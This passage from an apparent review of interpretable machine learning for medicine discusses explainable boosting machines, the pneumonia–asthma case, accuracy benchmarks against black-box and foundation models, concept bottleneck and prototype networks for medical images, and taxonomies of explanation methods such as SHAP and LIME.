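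Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pair terms, the method the EBM implements, to data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. In a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old network had probably learned such patterns too, but that nobody noticed because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them. The heart-rate curve also revealed that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored every normal value as zero.

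A developer can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. If the developer instead deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, the curves for related features would change and might reproduce the pattern. Editing the term will probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because the test data contain the same pattern, so deciding whether the edit improves the model requires medical judgement.

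The case has limits as evidence. Nobody used the networks to decide on admissions, so the case includes no observed harm. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted basic medical knowledge. If a false pattern had looked medically sensible, they could have seen it just as easily but would have been much more likely to accept it.

Caruana and colleagues also used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, from 3,956 features. The model had 4,456 terms, and they listed only the largest ones for individual patients. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the list began with 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the last year. They estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. This makes single predictions fairly easy to follow, but the model is far from Lipton's standard that a person can work through it as a whole.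 Caruana and colleagues did not test whether doctors understood the curves, and Slack and colleagues' participants had trouble with much smaller models.

### Different curves from the same data

An EBM's curves show exactly how it computes its predictions, but another additive model can fit the same patients with different curves. In the pneumonia model, the risk from age is flat up to 50, then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might be an artefact. When they fitted a GAM with splines, which are smooth curves, much of this detail disappeared. The spline model was less accurate, so they think the extra detail is probably real in general, though they do not claim that any particular jump is real.

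Anyone who read both models correctly would still draw different conclusions about 86-year-olds from each, because the models were built with different algorithms. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting the curves as causal, since they depend on which other features the model includes, as do the regression weights Lipton warns about.

More data reduces the chance variation in a model's curves. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, fitted EBMs separately to two years of a US health survey, each with more than 430,000 people. The curves from the second year stayed within the error bars of the first. But the same algorithm produced both sets of curves, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different algorithm would produce similar ones.

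### Accuracy across many data sets

Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model on their two hospital problems. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models match or beat the forests and boosted trees on both datasets. Logistic regression does worse on both, but part of the gap on the pneumonia data arises because it had to use the experts' ranges. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, about a tenth of whom presumably died, so differences of less than 0.01 on it may be due to chance.

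Comparisons by a model's own developers need some caution. Nori and colleagues' EBM came first or joint first on four of five data sets, but they ran every model on its default settings. One implementation of boosted trees scored 0.685 on credit-card fraud, where logistic regression scored 0.979, so the defaults did not suit it. On a heart-disease data set with 303 patients, they reported 0.916 for the EBM and 0.895 for logistic regression. Liyanage and Thayasivam quote a later version of that benchmark, in which the EBM scores 0.898 and logistic regression still scores 0.895.

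Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tuned their models much more thoroughly. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Black-box models may still be more accurate on some data sets.

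The largest test of readable models excluded black boxes, so it only compares readable models with each other. Billa and colleagues ran 16 methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 data sets. For quantities, the EBM ranked first. The next group was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, an additive neural network, and a regression with squared and interaction terms. Plain linear models were near the bottom. This order mostly held when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes left out of the training data.

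For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers found no stable ranking of the methods. The EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the results for the rest overlapped. The researchers also tried to predict which of two methods would do better from properties of the data set, such as its size and how much the classes overlapped. This worked when the outcome was a quantity, but not when it was yes-or-no. Since many clinical models predict yes-or-no outcomes such as death or readmission, a hospital has little choice but to try several methods on its own data.

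*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 published papers that tested both kinds of model, on 430 data sets in all. In the papers' own conclusions, the neural network was better on 27% of the data sets and the GAM on 19%. The papers often gave no clear verdict because they focused on another model. Doohan and colleagues' own analysis of the reported scores found neither kind consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets and those with more features, though this advantage shrank over the years.

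The typical data set in the review was small, with a median of 1,400 cases and seven features. Most of the networks were small too, and where papers gave the number of hidden layers, 70% had just one. Only 25 of the data sets came from health research. The review is therefore good evidence about ordinary tables and small networks, but weaker evidence about large hospital databases or the newest models.

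### The heart-attack survey

More recently, Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten models to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 people in a 2022 US telephone survey. The models included an EBM, boosted trees, a neural network and two tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables. It takes a new table of labelled cases as input and predicts further cases without retraining.

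Earlier studies of this survey often reported an AUROC near 0.89, and all ten models reached that level with all 39 features. But two of the features were a diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, which people often get because of a heart attack. Researchers call this target leakage, since such features reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Without these two, the AUROC of all ten models fell by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The table shows five of the models, with another column for results with 15 features that people can report without having seen a doctor.

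| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaked | 15 self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| Foundation model (TabICL) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Before the study, the researchers set 0.005 as the largest loss of AUROC they would accept from the EBM, and its AUROC was within that margin of every other model's. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes. When the researchers applied the trained models unchanged to the 2023 survey, the EBM's AUROC was 0.8395 and TabICL's was 0.8411.

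Logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, so the survey contains few complicated patterns for a black box to learn. An EBM that matches a foundation model on such data may not do so on harder problems. The outcome was also a self-reported past heart attack, which is easier to collect data on than a future one but less useful to predict.

The survey also shows why a hospital should look beyond the AUROC. The researchers trained several models, including the EBM, to give extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases. This didn't change how the models ranked patients, but it inflated the predicted risks so much that they were off by an average of 23 to 29 percentage points. Without the extra weight, the EBM's average error was 0.3 points. Boosted trees were affected too, so the problem was unrelated to readability.

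Editing also reduced a gap between the sexes. At the screening threshold that the researchers chose, the EBM detected a larger share of men's heart attacks than of women's, by 12.8 percentage points. Deleting all the terms that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features partly stand in for sex. Adjusting those terms instead, and resetting the baseline for each sex, cut the gap to 1.0 point. But using separate thresholds for men and women cut the gap in a black-box boosted-tree model to 1.1 points, so people can sometimes fix a known problem just as well without a readable model. The EBM's advantage was that people could see from its terms how sex entered the predictions.

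### Where readable models fall behind

Some readable models do much worse than black boxes on some tabular data sets. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared logistic regression and single decision trees with boosted trees on seven non-medical data sets. They scored each model by its F1 score, averaged over the classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

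| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the car data, logistic regression performs badly but a single tree is nearly as accurate as the less readable models, so the problem there is the linear form rather than readability itself. On the gesture data, both are much less accurate than those models. The comparison did not include an EBM, which might have closed some of the gaps.

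Elhadri and colleagues' own solution is a neural network whose final step adds up features that they describe with short rules. It scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost the same as the boosted trees. But explaining one prediction takes an average of 32 rules on the gesture data and 115 on the forest data. The researchers call the model fully interpretable, but its rules are fitted after training and cover only part of what each feature responds to, so they share the main weakness of post-hoc explanations.

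Tabular foundation models are newer competitors. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, TabPFN v2, which was trained in advance on about 100 million artificial data sets, beat every method its developers compared it with on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It took 2.8 seconds, while the other methods included combinations of models tuned for four hours. In tests by the industry site AIMultiple, such models also came first on small and medium tables, but boosted trees narrowly led on large tables of numbers. Running AIMultiple's full benchmark cost $0.68 in rented computing with TabPFN-3.5, a later version, and about $18 with a rival model, LimiX-2.

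The theoretical case for using simple models on small tables assumes that the simple and complex models both learn only from the table. A foundation model has already learned patterns in earlier training, so it may need far fewer of the hospital's own cases. The heart-attack survey had more than 265,000 training cases, so it could not test this advantage. A hospital with a few thousand records could test a foundation model and an EBM on the same held-out patients to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable EBM.

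## Readable models for images and text, and what they lose

A column in a table of patient data, such as age or lactate, means something to a doctor, but images have no such columns. A small colour photograph of a mole, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A logistic regression could give each number a weight, but nobody could interpret the weights, because the same pixel may fall on the mole in one photograph and on a hair in the next. Moving the camera slightly would change nearly every number without changing the diagnosis.

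Words are better units than pixels, but their meaning depends on their neighbours. "Pneumonia" is evidence for the disease in "signs of pneumonia" and against it in "no signs of pneumonia". A model that adds up one weight per word can give "no" a negative weight, but that weight is the same whichever finding the "no" refers to.

A neural network avoids this problem by building its own features in its layers, such as edges and textures in an image, or combinations of words in a text. Recognising what an image shows is often a low-noise task, where such complexity improves accuracy. But people cannot read the features, so developers of readable image models usually keep a network for the first stage and make only the later stages readable.

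### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. In this design, a network first scores an image for the presence of each of several named concepts, and a second, usually simple, model then predicts the diagnosis from these scores alone. *DermoGPT* (2026) describes dermatology as a natural fit because dermatologists already organise their work around the form of a lesion. Derm7pt, a collection of 2,022 skin images, has expert labels for seven such concepts, including streaks and a blue-whitish veil.

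Suppose the second stage uses three of the seven and gives melanoma the score

*s* = −3 + 1.5N + 2S + 2.5V

N is 1 if the lesion has an atypical pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines), S is 1 if it has irregular streaks, and V is 1 if it has a blue-whitish veil. Otherwise each is 0. The weights are invented, and the logistic curve turns *s* into a probability. If the first stage detects the pigment network and streaks but no veil, *s* is 0.5 and the probability of melanoma is 62%. A dermatologist who sees that the "streaks" are hairs can change S to 0, which lowers *s* to −1.5 and the probability to 18%.

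*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which its model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, after detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that one concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

The doctor can check whether a concept is present, but not how the network detected it, because the first stage is still a black box. That stage also makes mistakes. Two models in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) detected the seven Derm7pt concepts with average AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85.

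Experts also have to label the concepts. With seven concepts, they must make seven judgements per image in addition to the diagnosis, or about 14,000 judgements for Derm7pt. Few data sets have such labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the data sets used in 123 papers on these models and found that the most popular was a set of bird photographs, used in 72 papers. According to *SAGE* (2026), such models in pathology are also hard to change once trained.

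Developers can instead use a language model to write and label the concepts. De Santis and colleagues paid about 16 cents per concept to name it and label around 1,000 images. But the concept lists that language models wrote for skin images included "warm to the touch", which a photograph can't show.

### Missing concepts and leaking information

A bottleneck model discards anything in the image that its concepts do not cover. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect with pictures of two types of fictional robot, using their own rule to link body parts to type. A black-box network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the right seven concepts classified 84.5% correctly at first, and 92.0% after the researchers corrected all its concept errors.

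They then gave the model an incomplete list of foot shapes, as annotators might if they had seen only some of the robots. Its accuracy was 77.6% before corrections and 85.7% after all corrections, still below the black box's. For robots with unlisted feet, accuracy was only 77%, because no concept on the list described those feet.

Perfect corrections are also unrealistic. One test used a simulated expert who judged each concept correctly 80% of the time. With the right list of concepts, letting this expert correct at most one doubtful concept per robot raised accuracy to 88.6%, about the same as the black box. Accuracy fell back to 86.0% when the expert could overrule every concept. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time helped much less, because its mistakes were concentrated on the robots' knees, which the detector couldn't recognise either. In a clinic, then, a doctor's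 corrections would help most with features that the doctor can recognise but the software can't.

Information can also leak through the concept scores. The melanoma formula uses only 0 and 1, but many models pass on the detector's exact score, such as 0.71. During training, the network may learn to use small differences in the streaks score to encode other information about the lesion that helps predict melanoma. This raises accuracy, but the explanation then attributes the effect of that other information to streaks.

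De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier method on bird photographs by replacing its concepts with random words. The model still matched the black box while using only one or two of these words per prediction. The method had labelled each concept as present only in photographs of the species assigned to that concept, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species.

Leakage also undermines corrections. When Skirzyński and colleagues had software label the robot concepts, replacing the model's scores with the true values lowered its accuracy from 72% to 54%. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on the decimals. They saw the same drop on two real data sets. A dermatologist who properly corrected a concept in such a model could therefore get a worse diagnosis.

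The bottleneck is a clear advantage when the answer follows from a checklist. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models check pictures of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. The models could refer doubtful boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The bottleneck model decided 80% of the boards itself, compared with less than 3% for the black box. Diagnosing a condition defined by a fixed set of visible findings would resemble this task more closely than diagnosing melanoma does.

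### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by how closely its parts resemble stored parts of training images, called prototypes, so it needs no list of concepts. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models in medical imaging. In the best-known design, ProtoPNet, a network turns each region of the image into a list of numbers. The model compares these lists with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each diagnosis.

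Suppose a lesion matches two melanoma prototypes with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless-mole prototypes with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the first prototype of each pair has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, melanoma scores 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 and a harmless mole scores 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. The doctor sees the four matching regions beside the training images they resemble.

Prototypes require less labelling than concepts because the training images need only a diagnosis. However, the network may learn prototypes unrelated to disease, such as text on an X-ray or the edge of the image. To prevent this, training for IAIA-BL, a prototype model for mammograms, also used masks marking the relevant areas, which required extra labelling by experts. Developers can instead set the weights of such prototypes to zero after training, if they recognise them.

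Even a sensible-looking prototype can mislead. Le and colleagues point out that the numbers for a region may depend on pixels well outside the patch the doctor sees. The doctor also has to guess what the two patches have in common. Although the network calculates their similarity exactly, the doctor may think it matched them on their ragged borders when it matched them on colour.

Few researchers check for this. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed in detail, many used prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from few images. Only 26 offered explanations by image part or by similar case, and four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

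### Accuracy on medical images

De Santis and colleagues compared several bottleneck models with a black box on photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers for each diagnosis so that rare ones count equally. The black box scored 75.4%, and two earlier bottleneck methods scored between 64% and 65%. The authors' own model, which takes its concepts from the trained black box, scored 70.1% when limited to about five concepts per decision. Allowing more concepts raised its average score to 71.5% but also increased the potential for leakage.

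Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) compared a wider range of models in *DDxBasis*. Most of the models use the same pretrained image network, unchanged. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, except for chest X-rays, where it gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The black box in the first row is a small trained component that takes the image network's last layer as input.

| Model | Skin lesions | Blood cells | Bone marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
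|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.4 | 98.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| PIP-Net (prototypes) | 69.6 | 97.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| PNP (prototypes) | 73.8 | 97.9 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| DDxBasis (learned concepts) | 86.1 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published models | 85.3–87.5 | 98.9–99.0 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

The two prototype models usually did worse than the black box, by less than half a point to 18 points. DDxBasis, Huang and colleagues' model, beat the black box on every data set. Part of its lead comes from using all 12 layers of the image network, since a version that used only one scored 80.0 on skin lesions. The published models used other training methods, so the last row is only a rough guide to what black boxes can do.

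DDxBasis is also less readable than the melanoma formula. It learns its 144 concepts instead of using ones chosen in advance, and groups them into four to six scales. Separate software then names the scales. The scales' contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but some scales don't match a known medical term, and clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded test.

The grouping can still be useful. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and on 5% of the other lesions. The model learned to rely on the dot, and its balanced accuracy was only 58.1% on test images where the dot appeared on lesions with other diagnoses instead. Removing the one scale that carried most of the dot's influence raised balanced accuracy to 78.0%.

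The closest match between a readable model and its black-box counterpart comes from chest X-rays. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) cut each image into 64 squares, had one network score each square separately, and averaged the scores. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on whole images, using the same 223,414 X-rays. On ten findings, the average AUROC was 0.907 for the square-based model and 0.908 for the whole-image model; on all 14, it was 0.902 and 0.911. At the chosen thresholds, though, the square-based model detected 76.3% of true cases across the 14 findings, while the whole-image model detected 79.8%.

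This model does worse on pneumonia, and it cannot combine signs from distant parts of the chest, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. It also shows only which squares mattered, not which features in them the network detected. In one case it wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and the squares it relied on followed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. Heat maps of the ordinary network also highlighted the tube, but less clearly.

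Wienholt and colleagues also trained two prototype networks with their default settings. ProtoPNet did little better than guessing, and PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only a few findings. In Huang and colleagues' tests on other chest X-rays, PIP-Net reached an AUROC of 0.752, which suggests that such failures depend partly on how developers adapt and train the model.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that most explanation methods in pathology are still post hoc. An exception is ProtoMIL, which adds up concept scores across a slide that can contain billions of pixels. Baumgartner (2025) reports in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that ProtoMIL performed about as well as leading models on two data sets.

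In these studies, the models that came closest to black-box accuracy, or exceeded it, were mostly those that explained less. A model that only shows where it found evidence can lose almost no accuracy, while one limited to a handful of named concepts lost about five points on skin lesions.

### Predicting ratings from reviews

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared models that predict an Amazon review's star rating from its wording. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, divided equally among the five star ratings, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The simplest model, VADER, scores text using a fixed word list and a few rules. Logistic regression and a small neural network learned from word frequencies. They also tested BERT, a pretrained language network, in a version that its developers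 had already adapted to product reviews.

| Product category | VADER | Logistic regression | Small neural network | BERT | Regression with BERT's score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 28.8% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Office products | 31.9% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Automotive | 27.9% | 49.9% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| Video games | 24.9% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

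BERT beat logistic regression by 2 to 6 percentage points. The small neural network, trained on the same word frequencies as the regression, did hardly any better than the regression, so BERT's advantage probably comes from its pretraining and its use of word order, not simply from being a neural network. Adding BERT's score as an input to the regression sometimes gave the best result, but the combined model is no longer readable because that score comes from a black box.

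Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally rises as interpretability falls, with exceptions. Their interpretability score is weaker evidence than their accuracy figures because it combines the opinions of 20 experts with a count of parameters, and it lists three parameters for logistic regression, although a regression on words needs at least one weight for every word. BERT is old and small by current standards, so a newer language model might widen the gap. Predicting star ratings is also very different from interpreting clinical notes, where missing the word "no" can reverse a finding.

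### Large language models in clinical work

Each readable text model does one narrow job. *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses* (2026), for example, describes a model that sorts the words in reviews into topics and uses those topics to predict a rating. A large language model, by contrast, can summarise a patient's record, draft a discharge letter and answer a question about a drug interaction. No known readable model has a comparable range, so a hospital cannot compare the large language model's accuracy with that of a readable alternative for this work.

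Asking a language model to describe its findings before giving a diagnosis does not make it a true concept bottleneck. *DermoGPT* calls its arrangement a "soft" bottleneck. It tests whether a model's diagnoses are consistent with its descriptions of the lesion, but nothing forces the model to base the diagnosis on the description alone.

Skirzyński and colleagues describe a stricter version for single decisions, the typed decision model, in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions about a text and a separate rule turns the answers into a decision. A hospital might ask whether a discharge letter mentions a new blood thinner, a recent fall or poor kidney function, and send the patient to a pharmacist if at least two answers are yes. A doctor can read the rule, check each answer against the letter and correct any that are wrong. However, the rule cannot take into account another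 drug that causes bleeding unless someone included a question about it.

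## How explanation methods are classified

A hospital that buys a black-box model has to rely on post-hoc methods to explain it, and there are many to choose from. In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, Vilone and Longo (2021) found more than 200 articles that aimed to develop new explanation methods. Researchers have also published many competing taxonomies of these methods. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) lists six from 2021 alone.

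Nearly all taxonomies classify explanation methods by when the explanation arises, how much of the model it covers and what access to the model it needs. Some also classify them by what the method attributes the model's output to, what form the explanation takes and which question it answers. A reader can usually place a method on each of these six axes with a simple test.

### When it arises and how much it covers

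A built-in explanation is part of the calculation that produces the prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be deleted without changing the model's predictions. An EBM's curves are built in because the model cannot predict without them. A global surrogate tree, which is a decision tree trained to imitate a black box's outputs, is post hoc because the black box does not use it to predict.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which reviews more than 70 surveys of the field, uses two further categories. A blended model combines readable parts, such as logical rules, with unreadable ones. A self-explaining model produces an explanation as an extra output. The self-explaining examples include both ProtoPNet, which cannot classify an image without its prototypes, and an image classifier trained alongside a second network that writes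 a sentence to justify each answer. Removing the second network would not change the classifier's answers, so its sentences are post hoc by the deletion test.

Explanations are classified as local or global by whether each patient needs a new one. LIME fits a small linear model to a black-box model's predictions for altered copies of one case. Each patient needs a new fit, so the explanation is local. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. The plot is the same for every patient, so it is global.

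Some explanations cover a group of cases. Concept vectors, for example, measure how strongly a network's output for one class depends on a named property, such as stripes for the class "zebra". In pathology, it can be unclear what counts as one case, since a model may score thousands of small patches from a single slide. Innani and colleagues therefore put explanations of a region or a whole slide between local and global ones.

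Speith notes that the distinction between local and global applies to readable models too, such as very large decision trees.

### What access it needs and what it credits

A method is model-agnostic if it uses only a model's outputs for the cases submitted to it. Methods that need access to the model's internals are model-specific. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and an average prediction among the features. Its KernelSHAP version is model-agnostic, while TreeSHAP is model-specific because it uses the structure of tree-based models. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, two common methods for neural networks, are also model-specific. Grad-CAM draws a heat map from the activity in one of the network's late layers. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image.

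Innani and colleagues recommend model-agnostic methods for commercial software whose internals are hidden, but these methods often need more than access to the model. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values as in the earlier test on loan records, needs the true outcomes to measure the model's error. SHAP needs a set of reference patients. Schwalbe and Finzel add that many methods need a continuous score, so a hospital could not use them on software that shows only a yes-or-no alert.

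Explanation methods can attribute a model's behavior to input features, training data or internal parts of the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these feature, data and component attribution. They differ in what someone would have to remove to check the explanation directly: a value from the patient's record, a patient from the training data, or a part of the network.

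These checks differ greatly in how much computation they need. Removing a value or a part of the network only requires running the model again, but removing a training patient requires retraining it. For the 400 patients of the invented hospital, leaving out each one in turn would require training 401 models. A method that credits each patient fairly by considering every possible subset of the 400 would need more than 10^120 models. Researchers therefore use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving out a training case without retraining.

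### What form it takes and which question it answers

Vilone and Longo distinguish five forms of explanation: numbers, rules, text, pictures and mixtures of these. They argue that choosing the form first helps people find a suitable method, and that many people find numbers dull and hard to understand. Schwalbe and Finzel separate the type of information from the way it is presented. This distinction is useful for heat maps, which show feature scores as colours. Redrawing an explanation in another form without changing its content changes only the presentation.

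The question matters more to a doctor. In the invented model, a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate has a predicted risk of 0.45. A doctor could ask what led to this prediction ("why") or why the model did not predict a different risk, such as 0.15 ("why not"). The doctor could also ask what the model would predict if an input changed, such as if lactate were normal ("what if"), or which possible changes would bring the prediction to a target, such as a risk below 0.20 ("how to change").

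An explanation that answers one question may mislead someone asking another. With the hospital's 400 patients as the reference group, SHAP gives this patient's low blood pressure a score of 0.125, which is its share of the difference between the patient's predicted risk of 0.45 and the average of 0.20. But if the blood pressure were normal, the predicted risk would fall by 0.30, to 0.15.

Even a correct answer to "how to change" describes only what would change the model's prediction. A drug that lowered a patient's lactate would lower the predicted risk, but the patient might be just as likely to die. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, makes a similar point about counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Someone still has to specify which features can change in reality and what causes what.

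### Fourteen methods compared

The table applies the six tests to twelve widely used methods and, for comparison, to EBM curves and attention weights. Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute to set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. "Overall pattern" means a question about the model's general behaviour, one of the kinds of question Zhong lists.

| Method | Arises | Covers | Access needed | Credits | Form | Question |
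|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post hoc | One case | Inputs and outputs | Features | Scores | Why |
| KernelSHAP | Post hoc | One case | Inputs and outputs | Features | Scores | Why |
| TreeSHAP | Post hoc | One case | Tree structure | Features | Scores | Why |
| Partial dependence | Post hoc | Whole model | Inputs and outputs | Features | Curve | What if, on average |
| Permutation importance | Post hoc | Whole model | Inputs, outputs and true outcomes | Features | Scores | Overall pattern |
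| Grad-CAM | Post hoc | One case | Internals | Image regions | Heat map | Why |
| Integrated gradients | Post hoc | One case | Internals | Features | Scores or heat map | Why |
| Concept vectors | Post hoc | One class | Internals | Concepts | Scores | Overall pattern |
| Counterfactual | Post hoc | One case | Usually inputs and outputs | Features | Changed case | Why not, how to change |
| Influence functions | Post hoc | One case | Internals and training data | Training cases | Scores | Why |
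| Global surrogate tree | Post hoc | Whole model | Inputs and outputs | Features | Rules | Overall pattern |
| Language model's written reasons | Depends on timing | One case | Outputs | Whatever the text mentions | Text | Whichever the user asks |
| EBM curves | Built in | Whole model | The model itself | Features | Curves | Why, what if |
| Attention weights | Built in | One case | Internals | Parts of the input | Scores or heat map | Why, if the weights reflect importance |

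Reasons that a language model writes after its answer are post hoc, since deleting them would not change the answer. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, but the answer may not depend on them alone, as with DermoGPT's descriptions of lesions.

### Why the published schemes disagree

Speith reviewed eleven papers and found four ways of building a taxonomy of explanation methods. Some papers sort methods by how they work, for example by altering inputs or using gradients. Others sort them by what they produce, such as feature scores or a surrogate model. A third group classifies methods along separate dimensions. The rest mix these approaches, usually with four categories: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

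The four categories overlap. LIME belongs to all of them because it fits a simpler model, scores features, can show the result as a picture and explains one case at a time. Two of the mixed taxonomies also list visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods, although Grad-CAM is visual, local and model-specific.

Taxonomies can also disagree about how a method works. Speith found one that classed integrated gradients as gradient-based and the related method DeepLIFT as perturbation-based (it alters the input). Another reversed these labels. Integrated gradients could reasonably go in either group, because it computes gradients for a series of altered inputs. One taxonomy classed counterfactuals as local explanations and another classed them as examples, and both are right.

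Speith proposes adding two axes, one for how a method works and one for what it produces, and allowing a method to have more than one value on an axis. This removes many of the apparent contradictions. Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods, since a taxonomy is of little practical use until someone has classified real methods with it.

Disagreements about influence functions are more serious. Vilone and Longo describe them as measuring how much each feature contributes to a prediction, while Zhang and colleagues and Schwalbe and Finzel use the name for a method that measures the effect of training cases. The name could mislead someone who wants to find mislabelled patients in the training data, because that task needs the second method.

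The schemes also differ in what they count as an explanation method. Schwalbe and Finzel include t-SNE, which draws a map of a data set and does not need a model. Vilone and Longo leave out data-visualisation tools that were not designed to explain models.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to organise the field. They argue that feature, data and component attribution mostly rely on the same three techniques: removing or altering something, computing gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. Each technique has versions for different targets. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the effects of removing features, and a method called Datamodels does the same for training cases.

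This helps researchers because a weakness found in one area probably affects the others. For example, removing one feature at a time misses effects that depend on several features together, and removing one training case at a time misses the joint effects of several cases. The three techniques also overlap. Zhang and colleagues list LIME under linear approximation but acknowledge that it also works by altering inputs. Their table of representative methods omits concept vectors, which attribute a model's behavior to a named property instead of a feature, a training case or a component.

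In their August 2026 taxonomy, Innani and colleagues classify 21 methods used in pathology, 18 of them post hoc, by stage, access and scope. They also sort the methods into five families, based on backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients), perturbation (altering inputs), features, concepts and examples. The first two families are defined by how a method works and the other three by what its explanations contain, so the families overlap in the way Speith warned about. For example, SHAP is in the feature family, although KernelSHAP works by perturbation.

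More useful to a hospital is their list of five questions that a pathologist might ask:

- Where did the model focus?
- How much did each feature contribute?
- Does a highlighted region really influence the output?
- Why did the model decide this way, in clinical terms?
- What would flip the prediction?

For each question, they suggest methods and ways to check the results. For example, a pathologist who wants to know whether a highlighted region influences the output would cover or blur it and see whether the prediction changes.

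### Methods that do not fit one label

Many software tools average SHAP scores over patients to rank the features of a whole model. This turns local explanations into a global one, but it loses information. In the invented model, the SHAP score for blood pressure depends on both signs:

| Patient | Score for blood pressure |
|---|---|
| Both signs | +0.125 |
| Low blood pressure only | +0.075 |
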